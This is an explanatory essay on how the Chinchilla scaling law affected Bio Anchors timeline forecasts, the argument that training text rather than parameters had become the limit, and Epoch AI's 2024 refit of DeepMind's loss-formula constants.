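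### Holding size fixed or holding loss fixed

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarised new papers in a newsletter, thought the Chinchilla paper's effect on forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive depended on the forecasting method. The paper showed how to get much better capabilities from the same compute, so he thought people who extrapolate from recent progress should expect advanced AI sooner, unless they had already expected an even bigger improvement.

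Shah thought the DeepMind result's implications for Bio Anchors were less clear. Training a model with a given number of parameters now took significantly more compute, and changing only that setting makes the forecast later. Other settings might also need to change, particularly the size of model that transformative AI requires, but Shah did not think the result changed the reasoning behind that size very much. If he was right, a user of Bio Anchors should keep the same model size and accept the later date.

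The two ways of updating move the estimate of Gopher's training compute in opposite directions. Holding its size fixed raises the compute-optimal estimate to 17 times what DeepMind used, while holding its performance fixed lowers it. The 2022 loss formula predicts a loss of 1.99 for Gopher, and a compute-optimal model could reach that loss with between a quarter and a third of the compute DeepMind used, depending on whether one uses 20 tokens per parameter or the formula's own higher ratio.

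In August 2022, Cotra counted the Chinchilla result as a reason for longer timelines. A reader objected that this made no sense, because developers don't have to follow the new scaling law. If a developer could have reached transformative AI by training a huge model on relatively little text, they could still do so at the same cost. The reader concluded that discovering a second, cheaper method could only shorten timelines.

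The objection is correct if the old method would have worked. Cotra explained that she fixes the model's size from estimates of brain computation, then uses a scaling law to find how much data a model of that size needs. On this view, the old law underestimated how much data success requires, and a brain-sized model trained on the amount of text it prescribed would have fallen short. Another reader added that this makes sense if the human brain was trained roughly optimally. The brain's size then indicates how good a compute-optimal model of that size would be, and a higher data requirement makes the forecast date later. A forecaster who started from a target loss instead would move the date earlier.

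The reader who had objected accepted the logic but still thought the assumption was wrong. Brains and language models probably follow different scaling laws, and a future AI design might follow a third. The evidence from brain size therefore seemed too weak to outweigh the fact that better models had become cheaper. Only a forecaster who relied mainly on Bio Anchors would move the date later.

A participant in the March discussion attributed the longer forecast to the design of Bio Anchors. It bases the number of parameters on the computation needed to run a brain-like model, so the forecast date is the year in which a model that takes that much computation to run becomes affordable to train. This threshold doesn't change if researchers find that smaller models can do the same work. The participant thought the DeepMind result should lengthen the Bio Anchors timeline, but that actual timelines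 should get shorter unless there was too little text to train on.

A forecaster who assumes a brain-sized model cannot count the Chinchilla saving as part of the algorithmic progress that Bio Anchors already includes, because the saving comes from training a smaller model on more text. At the rate Cotra assumed, a threefold to fourfold saving is equivalent to four or five years of that progress. To use it, the forecaster would have to lower the required model size. The DeepMind paper contains no evidence about how far below brain size one could go, so this would need a separate argument about the brain.

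### Whether the brain is undertrained

One of Shah's readers wrote that the DeepMind paper had shortened their timelines because it implied that human brains are undertrained, at least on text. People read and hear very few words compared with the number of connections in their brains. If the 2022 scaling law applies to brains, a much smaller network trained on much more text should be able to match human performance.

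Shah thought this was another reasonable way to update. Cotra had taken the artificial network's size from biology and left the scaling law open, whereas the reader had assumed that brains follow the same scaling law as artificial networks and left the size open. Shah added a reason to expect that evolution had not found the compute-optimal split between parameters and data. In an artificial network, doubling the parameters increases training compute as much as doubling the data does. For an animal, a brain twice as large uses more energy, but learning from twice as much experience may require a childhood twice as long, with a greater risk of dying before reproducing. Evolution may therefore have favoured large brains with short training, even if a smaller brain with more experience would have used less computation.

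This undermines a defence of Bio Anchors made before the DeepMind paper came out. A critic had pointed out that scaling laws give the amount of data that makes the best use of a compute budget, not the amount needed for useful performance. Defenders replied that evolution was presumably also getting the best performance it could from its computation, so the compute-optimal amount of data was the right comparison. If experience was especially hard for evolution to obtain, that conclusion no longer follows.

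Shah also gave the main counterargument, that biological learning may be better than artificial learning and have a more favourable scaling law. A participant in the discussion of Cotra's update developed this at length, arguing that capability depends mostly on model size multiplied by training time, or roughly total compute, rather than on how a developer divides it. A small model can make up for its size by training longer. But a larger model learns more from the same new data, and the participant argued that learning quickly is what makes a system usefully intelligent. Humans outperform language models on many tasks after the equivalent of a few billion tokens, a hundredth or less of what the models see.

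The same participant attributed part of this to the quality of the data. Much of the text on the internet is poor, and the language models of 2022 were trained on it in no particular order. A child gets years of sensory experience, then language and schooling, with material that other people have chosen and arranged from easy to hard. A ratio of tokens to parameters measured on one kind of network and one kind of text may not hold for a different learner with better material. Someone else noted that people also choose what to look at next, which makes their data even more useful.

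Applying the 2022 loss formula literally to the brain supports these doubts. Suppose a brain has 10 trillion parameters, the figure one participant used, and learns from 3 billion tokens. According to the formula, it would have the same loss as a model with about 900 million parameters trained on 18 billion tokens. GPT-3 had nearly 200 times as many parameters as that model and was trained on 17 times as much text, yet it was far below human ability overall. The brain must either learn much more from each word than the formula allows or learn from something other than words.

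The second possibility came up in the same discussion. The participant who stressed learning speed estimated that a person receives about 10¹⁵ bits of sensory input over 30 years. Another asked how humans could then be called data-efficient, since this was far more data than any language model had received. The questioner guessed that a token holds at most 20 bits. At 20 bits per token, 10¹⁵ bits correspond to 50 trillion tokens, or 5 per parameter for a brain with 10 trillion parameters. The brain would then be only moderately undertrained, and a model trained with the same compute on 20 tokens per parameter would have half as many parameters.

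How far below brain size a developer could go therefore depends almost entirely on what counts as data. The formula makes the brain over 10,000 times too large if only language counts, which is not believable, but too large by a factor of only about two if all sensory input counts. The participant who gave the sensory estimate answered that most of those bits are repetitive and of little use, and that Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing in early childhood, shows that people can learn to reason without most of them. Participants also disagreed about whether the relevant training took place in childhood at all. If evolution counts as part of the training, the brain has had an enormous amount of data and a tightly limited size, which makes it overtrained. The reply was that the genome is far too small to store more than a fraction of what an adult brain contains.

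The argument that brains are undertrained is a good reason to doubt that transformative AI needs exactly as many parameters as the brain, but it does not provide a better number. Some forecasters have since used the amount of data a person learns from as an anchor instead of the size of the brain.

### Cotra's update of August 2022

Cotra had shortened her own timelines considerably by the time she discussed the DeepMind result. The table compares her updated estimates with her 2020 estimates, which were close to the Bio Anchors forecast.

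| Probability of transformative AI | Year, 2020 view | Year, 2022 view |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 2032 | about 2026 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 |
| 35% | not given | 2036 |
| 50% | about 2050 | about 2040 |
| 60% | about 2064 | 2050 |

She warned that the figures were volatile. Readers pointed out that 10% by 2026 and 15% by 2030 was an odd combination, because it left only 5% for the four years in between, in the middle of an investment boom. Some suggested moving the 10% mark to 2027 or 2028.

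She listed the change in exponent among her reasons for longer timelines, along with her surprise that companies had not done more to commercialise language models. She thought the reasons for shorter timelines were much stronger, and several of them affect the same calculation.

The most important change was a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020, Cotra had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially scientific research. By 2022, she thought automating most AI research might be enough. If such systems made AI research ten times faster, another ten years of work toward an AI scientist would take only one year. A model that only has to do AI research could also be smaller than one that has to do nearly everything.

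Cotra also no longer thought that the first transformative models had to pick up new skills as efficiently as people do. She now gave significant weight to the possibility that training one would take about as much compute as scaling up a language model to roughly brain size, with a horizon of about one second. A one-second horizon cuts the compute by a factor of 32 compared with the midpoint of her original short range, and by a factor of at least 10,000 compared with her earlier best guess of several hours.

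She also found that she had underestimated how much compute a dollar bought in 2020. Three corrections, of 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 times, raised her estimate more than ninefold. Even without her larger changes, this nearly offsets the tenfold increase from the new exponent in the 100,000-fold example.

Her other reasons were harder to put into the formula. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, when it could have stalled. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted. And if AI products made money, companies would invest more in chips and algorithms than past trends suggested.

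A critic disputed the lower bar, arguing that much of the surprising benchmark progress had come from combining fairly simple techniques with massive compute, so automating the researchers would speed up AI progress much less than Cotra expected. If compute is the bottleneck, an AI that does the researchers' work still has to wait for the same chips. This objection challenges the step from automated AI research to transformative AI, but not the shorter horizon or the price correction.

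Cotra said most of her changes came from thinking and talking with other people, and relatively few from events in the world. The DeepMind paper was one of the few specific results on her list, and it lengthened her forecast even though her overall revision shortened it.

### The forecast in 2026

By 2026, Alexander no longer found a median in the 2050s plausible. He put the range of informed opinion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. He still thinks Cotra got most of the structure right. She predicted that progress would come from scaling up compute, and her estimates of the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computation were close.

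Alexander traces the error mainly to algorithmic progress. He relies on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared a successor to Bio Anchors with measurements from Epoch AI. Cotra had expected the compute needed for a given result to fall by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch AI's figures imply 3.0. She had also left out the lengthening of training runs. Effective compute (actual compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) therefore grew by a factor of about 10.7 a year instead of 3.6.

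Cotra had said that she had done very little research on this input. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers needed 44 times less, a halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers cannot directly optimise for a task that no system can yet do. Alexander argues that she should have assumed faster progress, because matching AlexNet was an easy task by then, with most of the simple improvements already made, while the most advanced systems still had much more room for improvement. But even without Cotra's adjustment, the rate is only 1.7 times a year, well short of 3.0.

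Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to Bio Anchors added the possibility that AI speeds up its own development, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into Davidson's model, the date became 2030. Alexander takes this as evidence that one or two wrong inputs caused most of the error. But the 2030 date agrees with what forecasters believed in 2026 rather than with an observed event, so it does not confirm that Cotra correctly estimated the compute needed for transformative AI.

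*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply to the retrospective, presses this point, arguing that estimating the compute that advanced AI requires was the hard part of the problem. It notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who praised Cotra's model, improved on it mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimate of that compute. His success with the rest of the model would then not be evidence for the anchors.

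Alexander argues that the choice of anchor matters less than it seems because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel out. He says the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days is near the average, and using it alone barely changes the forecast. He also uses measurements by METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, to argue that the shortest horizons were too short and the longest too long. That comparison is loose because METR measures how long people take to do tasks that a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how long a model must act during training before it gets feedback. A model trained mostly with a short horizon could still learn to complete long tasks.

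Cotra continued to shorten her timelines. In a later exchange, she gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 for a milestone weaker than transformative AI. Her 2020 model gives about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. She has since joined METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) she wrote that predictions she had made about software engineering on 14 January felt much too conservative a month later.

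The exponent did not cause any of this lateness. Alexander does not mention it among the causes, and correcting it would have made the forecast even later. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, a tenfold higher requirement would have added two to four years. At the rate Epoch AI measured, it adds only about one year, which would move Crox's recalculated date from 2030 to 2031. The error in the growth rate was a much larger problem. Effective compute grew about three times faster each year than Cotra expected, and that error compounds to more than a factor of ten in little more than two years.

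The DeepMind result did contribute modestly to the error in another way, as one of the training improvements that Cotra didn't anticipate when she assumed slow algorithmic progress. Over five years, progress at 3.0 times a year compounds to a factor of about 240, compared with 4 at Cotra's rate. The DeepMind result accounted for a factor of between three and four at Gopher's scale.

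## The argument that data, not model size, had become the limit

In the Bio Anchors calculation, training data matters only because processing it takes compute. But developers also have to find the text, and under the 2022 law a model with 10 trillion parameters needs over 200 trillion tokens. In July 2022 nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous blogger on language models, argued on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, that these models were now limited by a lack of text rather than parameters. According to the post, *chinchilla's wild implications*, more text would bring large gains while more parameters would bring very small ones, so developers had no reason to build models of 500 billion parameters or more unless they could not get enough text.

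The post became one of the best-known interpretations of the DeepMind paper. Besiroglu and colleagues, who later corrected DeepMind's fitted constants, call the post popular and list it among the works that relied on the original values.

### Splitting the loss in two

The argument uses the loss formula from the 2022 paper:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Because the formula simply adds its terms together, anyone who knows a model's size and token count can work out how much of its loss comes from having too few parameters and how much from having too little text. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the calculation is:

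- Too few parameters: 406.4/(2.8 × 10¹¹)^0.34 = 406.4/7,799 = 0.052
- Too little text: 410.7/(3 × 10¹¹)^0.28 = 410.7/1,635 = 0.251
- Predicted loss: 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993

The shortage of text costs Gopher almost five times as much as the shortage of parameters. The same calculation for the other large models of the period gives these figures:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from too few parameters | Loss from too little text | Predicted loss |
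|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 168 billion | 0.066 | 0.295 | 2.052 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.993 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.042 | 0.259 | 1.991 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.937 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 0.042 | 0.192 | 1.924 |

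The differences look small because even an ideal predictor has a loss of 1.69. The correct token typically gets a probability of 13.6% at Gopher's predicted loss and 14.4% at Chinchilla's, and would get 18.5% from the ideal predictor.

Megatron-Turing NLG has nearly twice Gopher's parameters and took about 1.7 times the compute, yet its predicted loss is only 0.003 lower. PaLM's predicted loss is lower still, but about 85% of its predicted improvement over Gopher comes from training on more text. With twice Gopher's compute, doubling the parameters would lower the predicted loss by 0.011, while doubling the training tokens would lower it by 0.044.

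### An infinitely large model on Gopher's text

The formula also gives the lowest loss a model can reach with a fixed amount of text. As N grows, the parameter term shrinks toward zero, but the data term stays the same. nostalgebraist used this to compare Chinchilla with an imaginary model with infinitely many parameters, trained on the same 300 billion tokens as Gopher.

| Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss |
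|---|---|---|
| 280 billion (Gopher) | 300 billion | 1.993 |
| Infinite | 300 billion | 1.941 |
| 70 billion (Chinchilla) | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 |
| 280 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.905 |
| 70 billion | Infinite | 1.773 |
| 280 billion | Infinite | 1.742 |

On this fit, no model trained on 300 billion tokens, however large, could match the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Most developers had been using about that much text since GPT-3, so they could not have caught up just by enlarging their models.

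The comparison is close. An infinitely large model would need only about 320 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, and which one comes out ahead depends on how DeepMind rounded its constants. If the exponent for data were 0.283, which also rounds to 0.28, the infinite model would be slightly ahead. nostalgebraist warned readers not to trust the exact numbers, since DeepMind's other two methods disagree somewhat with the one behind this formula. Rounding doesn't change the broader result that unlimited parameters would bring Gopher to about the level Chinchilla reached with more text and a quarter of Gopher's parameters.

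The 2020 law also has a limit of this kind. *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?* (Nardo, 2022), a report written during a work trial at Epoch AI, gives that law as a formula in both model size (N) and data (D), and some loss remains even when N is infinite. The two laws differ in how much loss they add for a finite model size. For the same cases, the 2020 formula gives a loss of 1.52 for the infinite model, 1.63 for Gopher and 1.69 for Chinchilla. These values are not comparable with the 2022 ones, because the teams used different text and split it into tokens differently. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted their formula to models trained until they stopped improving. The order of the values is still informative, because Chinchilla performed better than Gopher although the 2020 formula predicted it would be clearly worse.

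DeepMind's tests also allow a rough check on the size of the gap. The 2022 formula predicts that Chinchilla's loss should be 2.8% below Gopher's. Hoffmann and colleagues measured a loss 3.5% lower on the part of the Pile made up of ordinary web pages. That is a reasonable match, given that Chinchilla also had a better optimizer and may have seen some of the test pages. Chinchilla's loss was 11% lower on computer code and 16% lower on old books from Project Gutenberg, so the formula is a poor guide to particular kinds of text.

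The 1.94 figure for an infinitely large model is an extrapolation. DeepMind fitted the formula to models of up to 16 billion parameters and assumed that limited training text adds the same amount to the loss at every model size. If very large models learn more from each token than the formula predicts, the lowest possible loss with 300 billion tokens is below 1.94.

### Counting the available text

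If text was the limit, the next question was how much of it existed. nostalgebraist tried to answer this from the papers describing the large models but found most of them too vague. The papers gave exact parameter counts, but often described the training text with little more than a label such as "books" and a size after filtering.

DeepMind's MassiveText is one of the better-documented collections of training text. Hoffmann and colleagues list the share of Chinchilla's training tokens that came from each part of it and how many times the model passed through that part. Dividing a part's share of the tokens by its number of passes gives its approximate size in tokens.

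| Part of MassiveText | Share of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens | Passes through the text | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MassiveWeb (web pages) | 45% | 1.24 | 510 billion |
| Books | 30% | 0.75 | 560 billion |
| C4 (web pages) | 10% | 0.77 | 180 billion |
| News | 10% | 0.21 | 670 billion |
| GitHub (code) | 4% | 0.13 | 430 billion |
| Wikipedia | 1% | 3.40 | 4 billion |

These parts add up to about 2.35 trillion tokens, but it is hard to know whether any of them could be made larger. Web scrapes contain a lot of junk, so developers filter them heavily, and DeepMind did not report how much of the web it had scraped before filtering. A bigger scrape would yield more text of the same quality if MassiveWeb came from a small one, but if it came from nearly the whole web, a developer who wanted more would have to accept worse pages.

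Google's web text raised the same problem. The company had filtered a collection of about 143 billion tokens for GLaM, its mixture-of-experts model, and then used an extended version for PaLM. That version supplied about 211 billion of PaLM's 780 billion training tokens, or 27%. This was less than half the size of MassiveWeb, and nostalgebraist could not tell whether Google had scraped less or filtered more strictly. According to the PaLM paper, Google stopped training at 780 billion tokens because parts of its collection would have started to repeat after that, which suggested that good text was getting scarce.

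Data looked scarcer in specialised fields. Most public code is on GitHub, and several teams had already scraped much of it. nostalgebraist guessed, generously, that about 1 trillion tokens of code existed. That is enough to train a compute-optimal model of 50 billion parameters on code alone, by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. The papers on arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post most of their research, came to about 21 billion tokens, enough for a model of 1 billion parameters. A developer can scrape more web pages but cannot easily obtain ten times as many physics papers.

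By nostalgebraist's estimate, all the collections together held about 3.2 trillion tokens. The estimate was meant to err on the high side, and it assumed no overlap between DeepMind's and Google's web pages. Even so, the total was less than a third of the 10.8 trillion tokens that a model of PaLM's size needs at 20 tokens per parameter. It was enough for a compute-optimal model of at most 160 billion parameters, slightly smaller than GPT-3, and training that model would take only about five times Gopher's compute.

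The loss formula makes the shortage look even more serious. Training on the entire inventory of 3.2 trillion tokens, instead of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion, lowers the data term from 0.163 to 0.129. Halving the term from 0.163 would take about 17 trillion tokens, or 12 times Chinchilla's text. An infinitely large model trained on the entire inventory would reach a loss of 1.82, worse than the 1.77 that a model of Chinchilla's size would reach with unlimited text.

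### What the inventory left out

The total covers only text that developers had already collected, filtered and described in papers. It leaves out web pages that nobody had scraped or that the filters had removed, private messages, email, speech that software could transcribe from audio and video, and text generated by language models. ESRogs, a reader of Nardo's report, expected developers to get around the limit with generated text, and thought this could work if they checked the text before training on it.

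The estimate of 3.2 trillion tokens changed meaning as other people used it. Nardo presented it as the total amount of publicly available text and, in one projection, assumed that text was free up to that limit and unavailable beyond it. Nardo recognised that the real cost would rise gradually as developers used up the easy sources. In that case, a developer would use somewhat more parameters and somewhat less text than is compute-optimal, and would pay for more text when it was worth the money. Nardo also expected companies with large stores of private text, such as Facebook, Google and Apple, to gain an advantage.

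The figure of 3.2 trillion tokens was much too low as an estimate of the text that developers could obtain. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, nearly five times that total. This supports nostalgebraist's complaint that the papers were too vague to settle the matter, and counts against readers who took the total as an estimate of all public text. Predicting when developers will run out is a separate problem that requires forecasts of how fast supply and demand will grow.

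The post also assumed, as the DeepMind paper had, that a model sees each piece of text only once. This keeps the formula simple because D can stand for both the amount of text and the length of training. If a model can learn something from a second reading, these two quantities can differ, and the same text can support more training. Chinchilla itself repeated some text. It went through Wikipedia more than three times and MassiveWeb about one and a quarter times, so roughly 130 billion of its 1.4 trillion training tokens were repeats. The 400 smaller runs behind the formula used less than one full pass through the data, so they provide no evidence of how much repeated text is worth.

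### Whether intelligence needs the missing text

Even if the inventory of available data is correct, a limit on loss might not limit what AI systems can do. Veedrac, a reader of the post, objected that a low loss may require data that general intelligence does not need.

The loss is an average over every token, including surnames, dates, prices and the details of obscure events. A model can predict many of these only if it has read the relevant fact, and rare facts appear in few documents, so reducing the loss further may require an enormous amount of text. But patterns of reasoning recur in documents on every subject, and a model might learn them from much less. A large part of Gopher's 0.251 could then come from missing trivia, and a system could become very capable while its loss stayed well above 1.69.

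Gopher and Chinchilla give some idea of what extra text buys, since Chinchilla had nearly five times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues report these scores:

| Test | What it measures | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, five examples given | Recall of facts | 63.6% | 73.2% |
| RACE-h | Reading comprehension | 71.6% | 82.3% |
| HellaSwag | Common sense | 79.2% | 80.8% |
| PIQA | Common sense about physical objects | 81.8% | 81.8% |
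| MMLU, high school mathematics | Solving problems | 23.7% | 31.9% |
| MMLU, college mathematics | Solving problems | 37.0% | 32.0% |
| MMLU, formal logic | Reasoning | 35.7% | 33.3% |

The large gain in factual recall and the very small gains in common sense fit Veedrac's objection. Chinchilla also did worse than Gopher on four BIG-bench tasks, and two of them, mathematical induction and logical arguments, fit the objection too. The large gain in reading comprehension does not fit, because RACE-h supplies the passage and the model doesn't have to remember it. The mathematics and logic scores on MMLU are hard to interpret because neither model scored far above the 25% expected from guessing. Chinchilla also had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so the table shows the combined effect of more text and a smaller model.

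Later developments favour Veedrac more clearly. By 2025, companies had found that reasoning training could improve models cheaply, which is what one would expect if many useful abilities depend on something other than training on more web text. This doesn't show that web text had stopped mattering, because the companies started with models already trained on trillions of tokens.

### One recipe and one kind of text

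The loss formula describes one type of neural network, trained in one way on text mostly from the web, books and news. In a comment on Nardo's report, jacob_cannell argued that the DeepMind result should mainly reduce people's confidence that such scaling laws apply generally. The human brain needs far less text, so a data-efficient way of learning must exist. On this view, the shortage of text results from a flaw in how the models are designed and trained, and a developer who found a better method would not face the same limit.

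The DeepMind paper gives some support for this. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find training methods that raise the exponents. They noted that in theory the data penalty could shrink as fast as 1/D^0.5, where D is the amount of training text, whereas they measured 1/D^0.28. Halving the penalty takes 12 times as much text with the measured exponent, but would take only four times as much with an exponent of 0.5. They also cited other DeepMind work on models that look up passages in a large database while they run, which in effect increased the text seen during training about tenfold.

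DeepMind found much the same balance between parameters and tokens in its experiments on web pages and code, so the complaint about the kind of text is weaker for that balance. But those experiments did not produce a separate loss formula for code. nostalgebraist's claim that much more code would bring very large gains therefore relies on a formula fitted to general text, and the constants for code could be quite different.

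jacob_cannell also objected to the way researchers measure capability. The more of the internet a model reads, the more likely it is to have seen the test questions, so its scores may rise even if it has become no better at the underlying tasks. Another commenter, Noosphere89, replied that a model that only memorised would need parameters in proportion to its data, and that actual models need fewer, so they must be compressing what they read, which takes some intelligence. jacob_cannell answered that his point did not depend on models being pure memorisers, because exposure to test questions distorts the scores either way. That distortion would make extra text look more valuable than it is when researchers judge it by test scores, but would not change the loss formula, which DeepMind fitted to losses measured during training.

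### The dispute over publishing the argument

Some readers of the post cared less about whether it was right than about whether it should have been public. People who believe that advanced AI could be dangerous and that safety research needs more time have a reason not to tell developers how to build better models. One reader estimated that spreading the argument had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. nostalgebraist questioned how a blog post about a published paper would have had that effect.

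Epoch AI estimates that training compute grows fivefold each year. At that rate, one to four weeks of progress is equivalent to 3% to 13% more compute. The post would have had to save the leading developers about that much compute, or lead them to an equally valuable improvement sooner than they would otherwise have found it.

Nardo estimated that Google wasted about $9 million of the $12 million it spent training PaLM because DeepMind had not shared its 2022 scaling results in time. The calculation used too low a token count for PaLM, but correcting this hardly changes the result. Under the Chinchilla loss formula, a model of about 84 billion parameters trained on 1.7 trillion tokens would match PaLM's predicted loss with a third of the compute PaLM used.

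DeepMind published the scaling law in March 2022, four months before nostalgebraist's post. It had already concluded that "an increased focus on dataset scaling is needed" and included the formula and constants that nostalgebraist used. For the post to speed up AI, somebody at a leading laboratory would have had to learn something from it that they had not taken from the paper, and change a training run or start collecting text sooner as a result. The post's inventory of text is the most likely source of such new information, since the DeepMind paper had nothing like it. But a laboratory with its own web scrape would have known more about the supply of text than an outsider could learn from papers, so the post seems unlikely to have sped up AI by several weeks.

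The post's influence on forecasters is easier to trace. Within two months, Nardo had used the post's total to project when text would run out, and a reader had raised the same figure with Cotra as a possible obstacle to transformative AI.

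## The 2024 refit and what it did to the data argument

nostalgebraist's comparison favoured Chinchilla over an infinitely large model by only 0.004, so it depended on the exact constants in DeepMind's loss formula. In April 2024, four researchers at Epoch AI reported that those constants were wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues fitted the same formula again, and with their values the infinitely large model comes out ahead. Their correction weakens the claim that adding parameters had become nearly useless, but the models of 2020 to 2022 still come out short of text.

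### Recovering the data from a figure

The DeepMind paper shows its training runs as coloured dots on a chart. A dot's position gives the model's size and training compute, and its colour gives the final loss. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the chart to a format that stores the exact position and colour of every dot. They used the axis labels to turn positions into sizes and compute, and matched each colour against the chart's colour scale to get the loss. The number of training tokens, D, follows from D = C/(6N), where C is compute and N is model size.

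"Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt" recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs from a figure in the Chinchilla paper. The figure's colour scale has only 256 shades, so each recovered loss is accurate to about 0.01. Its size axis has no tick marks, so the reconstruction assumes that each label is centred on its value.

Besiroglu and colleagues left five runs out of their main fit. These runs had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter and, for reasons the team could not explain, losses up to 70% higher than those of other models trained with similar compute.

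| Constant | As printed in 2022 | Before rounding | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The values before rounding come from comments DeepMind's team left in the paper's source file. The higher data exponent, β, partly offsets the fivefold change in B, because a larger B with a steeper exponent can give similar losses over the range of the data. The increases in β and the floor, E, matter more. Together they mean that existing models are closer to the ideal predictor and that extra text closes the gap faster.

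### What went wrong in the original fit

One sign of a problem was that DeepMind's third method gave a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, while DeepMind used 20. The refit gives about 20 with the same formula, so the disagreement came from the constants rather than the formula's shape.

The reported precision was also implausible. Hoffmann and colleagues gave an 80% confidence interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that relates the best model size to compute. The refit estimates it at 0.513 with a standard error of 0.018, which makes the interval about 50 times wider. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, an interval as narrow as the original would take about 2,500 times as many runs, or about 600,000 in total.

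The DeepMind team confirmed the mistake. Sebastien Borgeaud, one of the lead authors, explained that the fitting program had minimised the average error over all the runs instead of the sum. The program stops when another adjustment would barely change the number it is minimising. An average over hundreds of runs is hundreds of times smaller than the sum, so the changes looked negligible too early and the program stopped before finding the best constants.

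This also explains the narrow interval. To estimate the uncertainty, the team repeated the fit on 100 random samples of the data and measured how much the results varied. The program stopped early each time, with the constants still close to where they had started, so the results hardly varied.

Besiroglu and colleagues found that rounding accounts for most of the printed formula's poor fit to the recovered data. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone makes the data term about 13% too large for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. But the unrounded constants still fit clearly worse than the refit, and they still imply far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

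### Gopher and Chinchilla recalculated

The figures below are calculated from the three sets of published constants. The infinitely large model trains on 300 billion tokens, the same number as Gopher.

| Quantity | As printed in 2022 | Before rounding | Refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: loss from too few parameters | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.050 |
| Gopher: loss from too little text | 0.251 | 0.221 | 0.132 |
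| Chinchilla: loss from too few parameters | 0.083 | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla: loss from too little text | 0.163 | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Gopher: predicted loss | 1.993 | 1.967 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla: predicted loss | 1.937 | 1.921 | 1.974 |
| Infinitely large model: predicted loss | 1.941 | 1.914 | 1.949 |

The refit roughly halves the data terms but hardly changes the parameter terms. With the refitted constants, the infinitely large model reaches a loss of 1.949, which is 0.025 lower than Chinchilla's. It would need about 190 billion tokens to match Chinchilla, compared with 320 billion under the printed constants.

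The claim was already wrong under DeepMind's unrounded constants, which gave the infinitely large model a loss 0.007 lower. The refit also reverses a related comparison. Under the printed constants, an infinitely large model trained on nostalgebraist's inventory of 3.2 trillion tokens does worse than a model of Chinchilla's size with unlimited text. The refit predicts a loss of 1.873 for the infinitely large model and 1.899 for the smaller one.

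The refit also changes what the formula implies about Chinchilla. With the printed constants, which came from a faulty fit, Chinchilla's shortage of text seems to add twice as much to its loss as its shortage of parameters. That suggests text was the main limit even for well-designed models. With the refitted constants, the two terms are nearly equal, and doubling either Chinchilla's parameters or its text would lower the loss by 0.017.

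Gopher was still short of text under the refit. Limited text adds 2.6 times as much to its loss as limited parameters do, down from almost five times under the originally published constants. Doubling Gopher's text would lower the loss by 0.030, and doubling its parameters would lower it by 0.011. Under the refit, a developer could now match Chinchilla's loss with Gopher's 300 billion tokens, but the model would need about 2.2 trillion parameters and nearly seven times Chinchilla's training compute. For a developer who could get more text, making the model larger instead was still a poor use of money.

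The refit strengthens the rule that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate, because all three of DeepMind's methods now support it. For Chinchilla's compute budget, the optimum under the refit is 73 billion parameters and 1.3 trillion tokens, very close to what DeepMind chose. The refit doesn't change nostalgebraist's estimate that a model of PaLM's size needs 10.8 trillion tokens, since that estimate relies on the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter and not on the loss formula.

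### How far to trust the reversal

An infinitely large model has zero tokens per parameter, and the formula seems to work worst when that ratio is low. The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues left out had the fewest tokens per parameter, and they did much worse than the formula predicts. If very large models trained on little text generally do worse than predicted, the infinitely large model might do worse than Chinchilla after all. Including the five runs in the fit puts the infinitely large model even further ahead, with a predicted loss of 1.97 compared with Chinchilla's 2.01, but this doesn't settle the question because the formula still fits those runs badly.

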